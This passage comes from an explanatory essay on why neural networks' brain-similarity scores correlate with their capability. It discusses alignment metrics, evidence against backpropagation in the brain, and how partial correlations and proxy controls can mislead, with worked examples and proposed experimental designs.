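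The team applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 pictures with matching text. The correction lowered the correlation between the pairs' linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. With a different measure, the share of each input's ten nearest neighbours that are the same in both models, the correlation was still about 0.85 after the correction.

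Gröger and colleagues therefore propose refining the hypothesis into an "Aristotelian" version, in which networks come to agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) explain the disagreement by ranking the criteria from weak to strong. They argue that the Platonic claim is about one of the strongest forms of agreement, but its evidence comes from neighbour overlap, one of the weakest. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more basic doubt that some of the apparent agreement reflects spurious correlations rather than a shared reality.

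This matters for brain scores because size also makes networks more capable. If size inflates the similarity measure, capability and brain-likeness would correlate even without shared features. The 630-model study is less vulnerable to this problem than most, partly because it scored every model at the same relative depth.

Convergence with brains is also incomplete. The essay *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (Mineault, November 2026) lists four gaps between networks and brains. One is that networks predict only about half of the variance in high-level visual neurons. That figure has barely changed in ten years, and Mineault sees no sign that more data or larger models will raise it.

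The reverse-prediction experiments found that brain recordings can't predict many directions of activity in networks. Mineault suggests that brains and networks share a small core of strong dimensions, while each network adds many weak ones of its own. Measures dominated by the strongest dimensions, such as CKA, would detect the core and largely miss the rest. This fits the common-cause explanation, because the core could be what all well-trained networks learn and the extra dimensions could supply much of the difference in capability. Another gap in the evidence is that nobody has shown that the extra dimensions do this. Mineault also suggests that they may instead be fragile features that a network would be better without. In support, networks trained to resist deliberately misleading images have more units that brain recordings can predict.

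### Similar representations from different learning

Brains and networks might resemble each other because they learn in the same way. Networks learn by backpropagation, which runs an input forward through the layers, then works backwards from the error to calculate corrections to each layer, called gradients. If the brain did something similar, signals resembling the gradients should appear after the forward response and travel from later areas to earlier ones.

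Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*, looked for signs of backpropagation in the brain using DINOv3 and seven other vision models. The activations of deeper layers tended to match areas further from V1 best, with a correlation of 0.35 between layer depth and distance from V1. For gradients the correlation was −0.27, so later layers tended to match earlier areas, the opposite of the order expected from backpropagation. The gradients of all layers also matched the brain best at the same moment, whereas backpropagation would produce them one after another.

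The gradients did predict some brain activity that the forward responses missed, mainly in higher visual areas and more than half a second after the picture appeared. That activity may reflect a learning signal, but it doesn't follow the order backpropagation would produce. The spatial correlation is weak (p = 0.04), and adults looking at pictures may not be learning much, so the study can't entirely rule out backpropagation in the brain. If the result holds, though, a shared learning algorithm is an unlikely common cause. The data and the demands of the task become more plausible causes, since two different learning processes could still extract the same features from similar scenes.

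### What a partial correlation can exclude

Researchers usually test for a common cause by measuring it and calculating the correlation that remains when it is held constant. For brain score *B*, capability *C* and a control *S*, this partial correlation is

$$r_{BC\cdot S}=\frac{r_{BC}-r_{BS}\,r_{CS}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{BS}^2)(1-r_{CS}^2)}}$$

Suppose the breadth of a network's features correlates at 0.9 with both brain score and capability, and nothing else connects brain score to capability. Brain score and capability then correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Controlling for breadth itself makes the numerator of their partial correlation 0.81 − 0.81 = 0, so no correlation remains.

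A proxy such as model size removes only part of the link. If it correlates at 0.8 with breadth, it correlates with *B* and *C* at only 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and

$$r_{BC\cdot S}=\frac{0.81-0.72^2}{1-0.72^2}\approx 0.61$$

| Proxy's correlation with the true cause | Correlation that remains |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 |
| 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0 |

Controlling for a proxy for the common cause, even a very good one, leaves some correlation that a reader could mistake for a direct link. The same happens when we control for the common cause itself but measure it inaccurately.

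The figures from the 630-model study are well within this range. A single common cause would produce the language correlations (0.89, and 0.54 after controlling for size) if it correlated at 0.94 with both brain score and performance and at 0.92 with size. For the vision correlations (0.53 and 0.31), it would need to correlate at 0.73 with both brain score and performance and at 0.78 with size. These values are illustrative, but they show that the correlations left after controlling for size don't rule out a common cause.

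Research on prediction in the brain offers a real example of an inadequate control. Some studies had treated brain activity that carries information about the next word as evidence that the brain predicts that word. But words in natural speech depend on one another, so activity related to the current word already carries some information about the next. *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?* (Antonello, 2026), a commentary on work by Schönmann and colleagues, explains that they found the same apparent sign of prediction in two systems that don't predict anything. The usual correction, statistically removing the next word's information, did not solve the problem.

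A partial correlation of zero can mislead too. Suppose being brain-like gives a network broad features, and those features make it capable. If each link has a correlation of 0.9, brain score and capability again correlate at 0.81, and controlling for breadth again leaves 0. A common cause would produce the same numbers, but here brain-likeness does contribute to capability. The zero shows that breadth accounts for the correlation, but not whether breadth causes both brain-likeness and capability or is a step between them.

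Yu and colleagues could still apply this test to local dimension. If local dimension were the only link between brain score and accuracy, the correlation between the two should equal the product of their correlations with local dimension. A clear departure from that product would show that something else connects them.

### Designs that could separate the explanations

Researchers could separate brain-likeness from how much a network has learned by comparing models with the same training loss. They would train many language models on the same text, vary their designs and random starting points, and save each one when it reaches that loss. They would then test whether the more brain-like models do better on other tasks. An 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 requires about 85 models, far more than most studies have trained.

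Matching models by loss hides any benefit that brain-likeness provides by lowering the loss. The researchers should therefore also record how much computation each model needed to reach the matched loss. If the more brain-like models need no less computation and do no better on other tasks afterwards, brain-likeness probably contributes little.

**Varying the training data** could separate capability from brain-likeness. The DINOv3 experiment already includes models trained on photographs and on satellite images, and researchers could test both on comparable tasks in each domain, such as recognising rooms and types of land use. If good features depend on the data, the satellite model should do better than the photograph model on land use despite its lower brain score. If every visual skill requires brain-like representations, the satellite model should do poorly on land use until its brain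 score rises. The people scanned would have to see both kinds of image, so that the brain scores don't favour either model.

Controlling for similarity to other networks would show whether there is anything special about resembling a brain. The reference networks should come from different families than the models under test. Yu and colleagues chose theirs for accuracy, which researchers should avoid because similarity to the most accurate network may partly measure accuracy.

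Unequal noise could make this control misleading. Suppose brain-likeness causes capability and correlates with it at 0.9. Because brain recordings are noisy, the brain score correlates with true brain-likeness at only 0.8. Similarity to other networks has no recording noise, and suppose it correlates with true brain-likeness at 0.95. Brain score and capability then correlate at 0.72, but controlling for similarity to other networks reduces this to 0.21. A researcher might wrongly conclude that resembling a brain hardly matters. To make the comparison fair, researchers could add noise to the reference networks' activity until it is as unreliable as the brain recordings.
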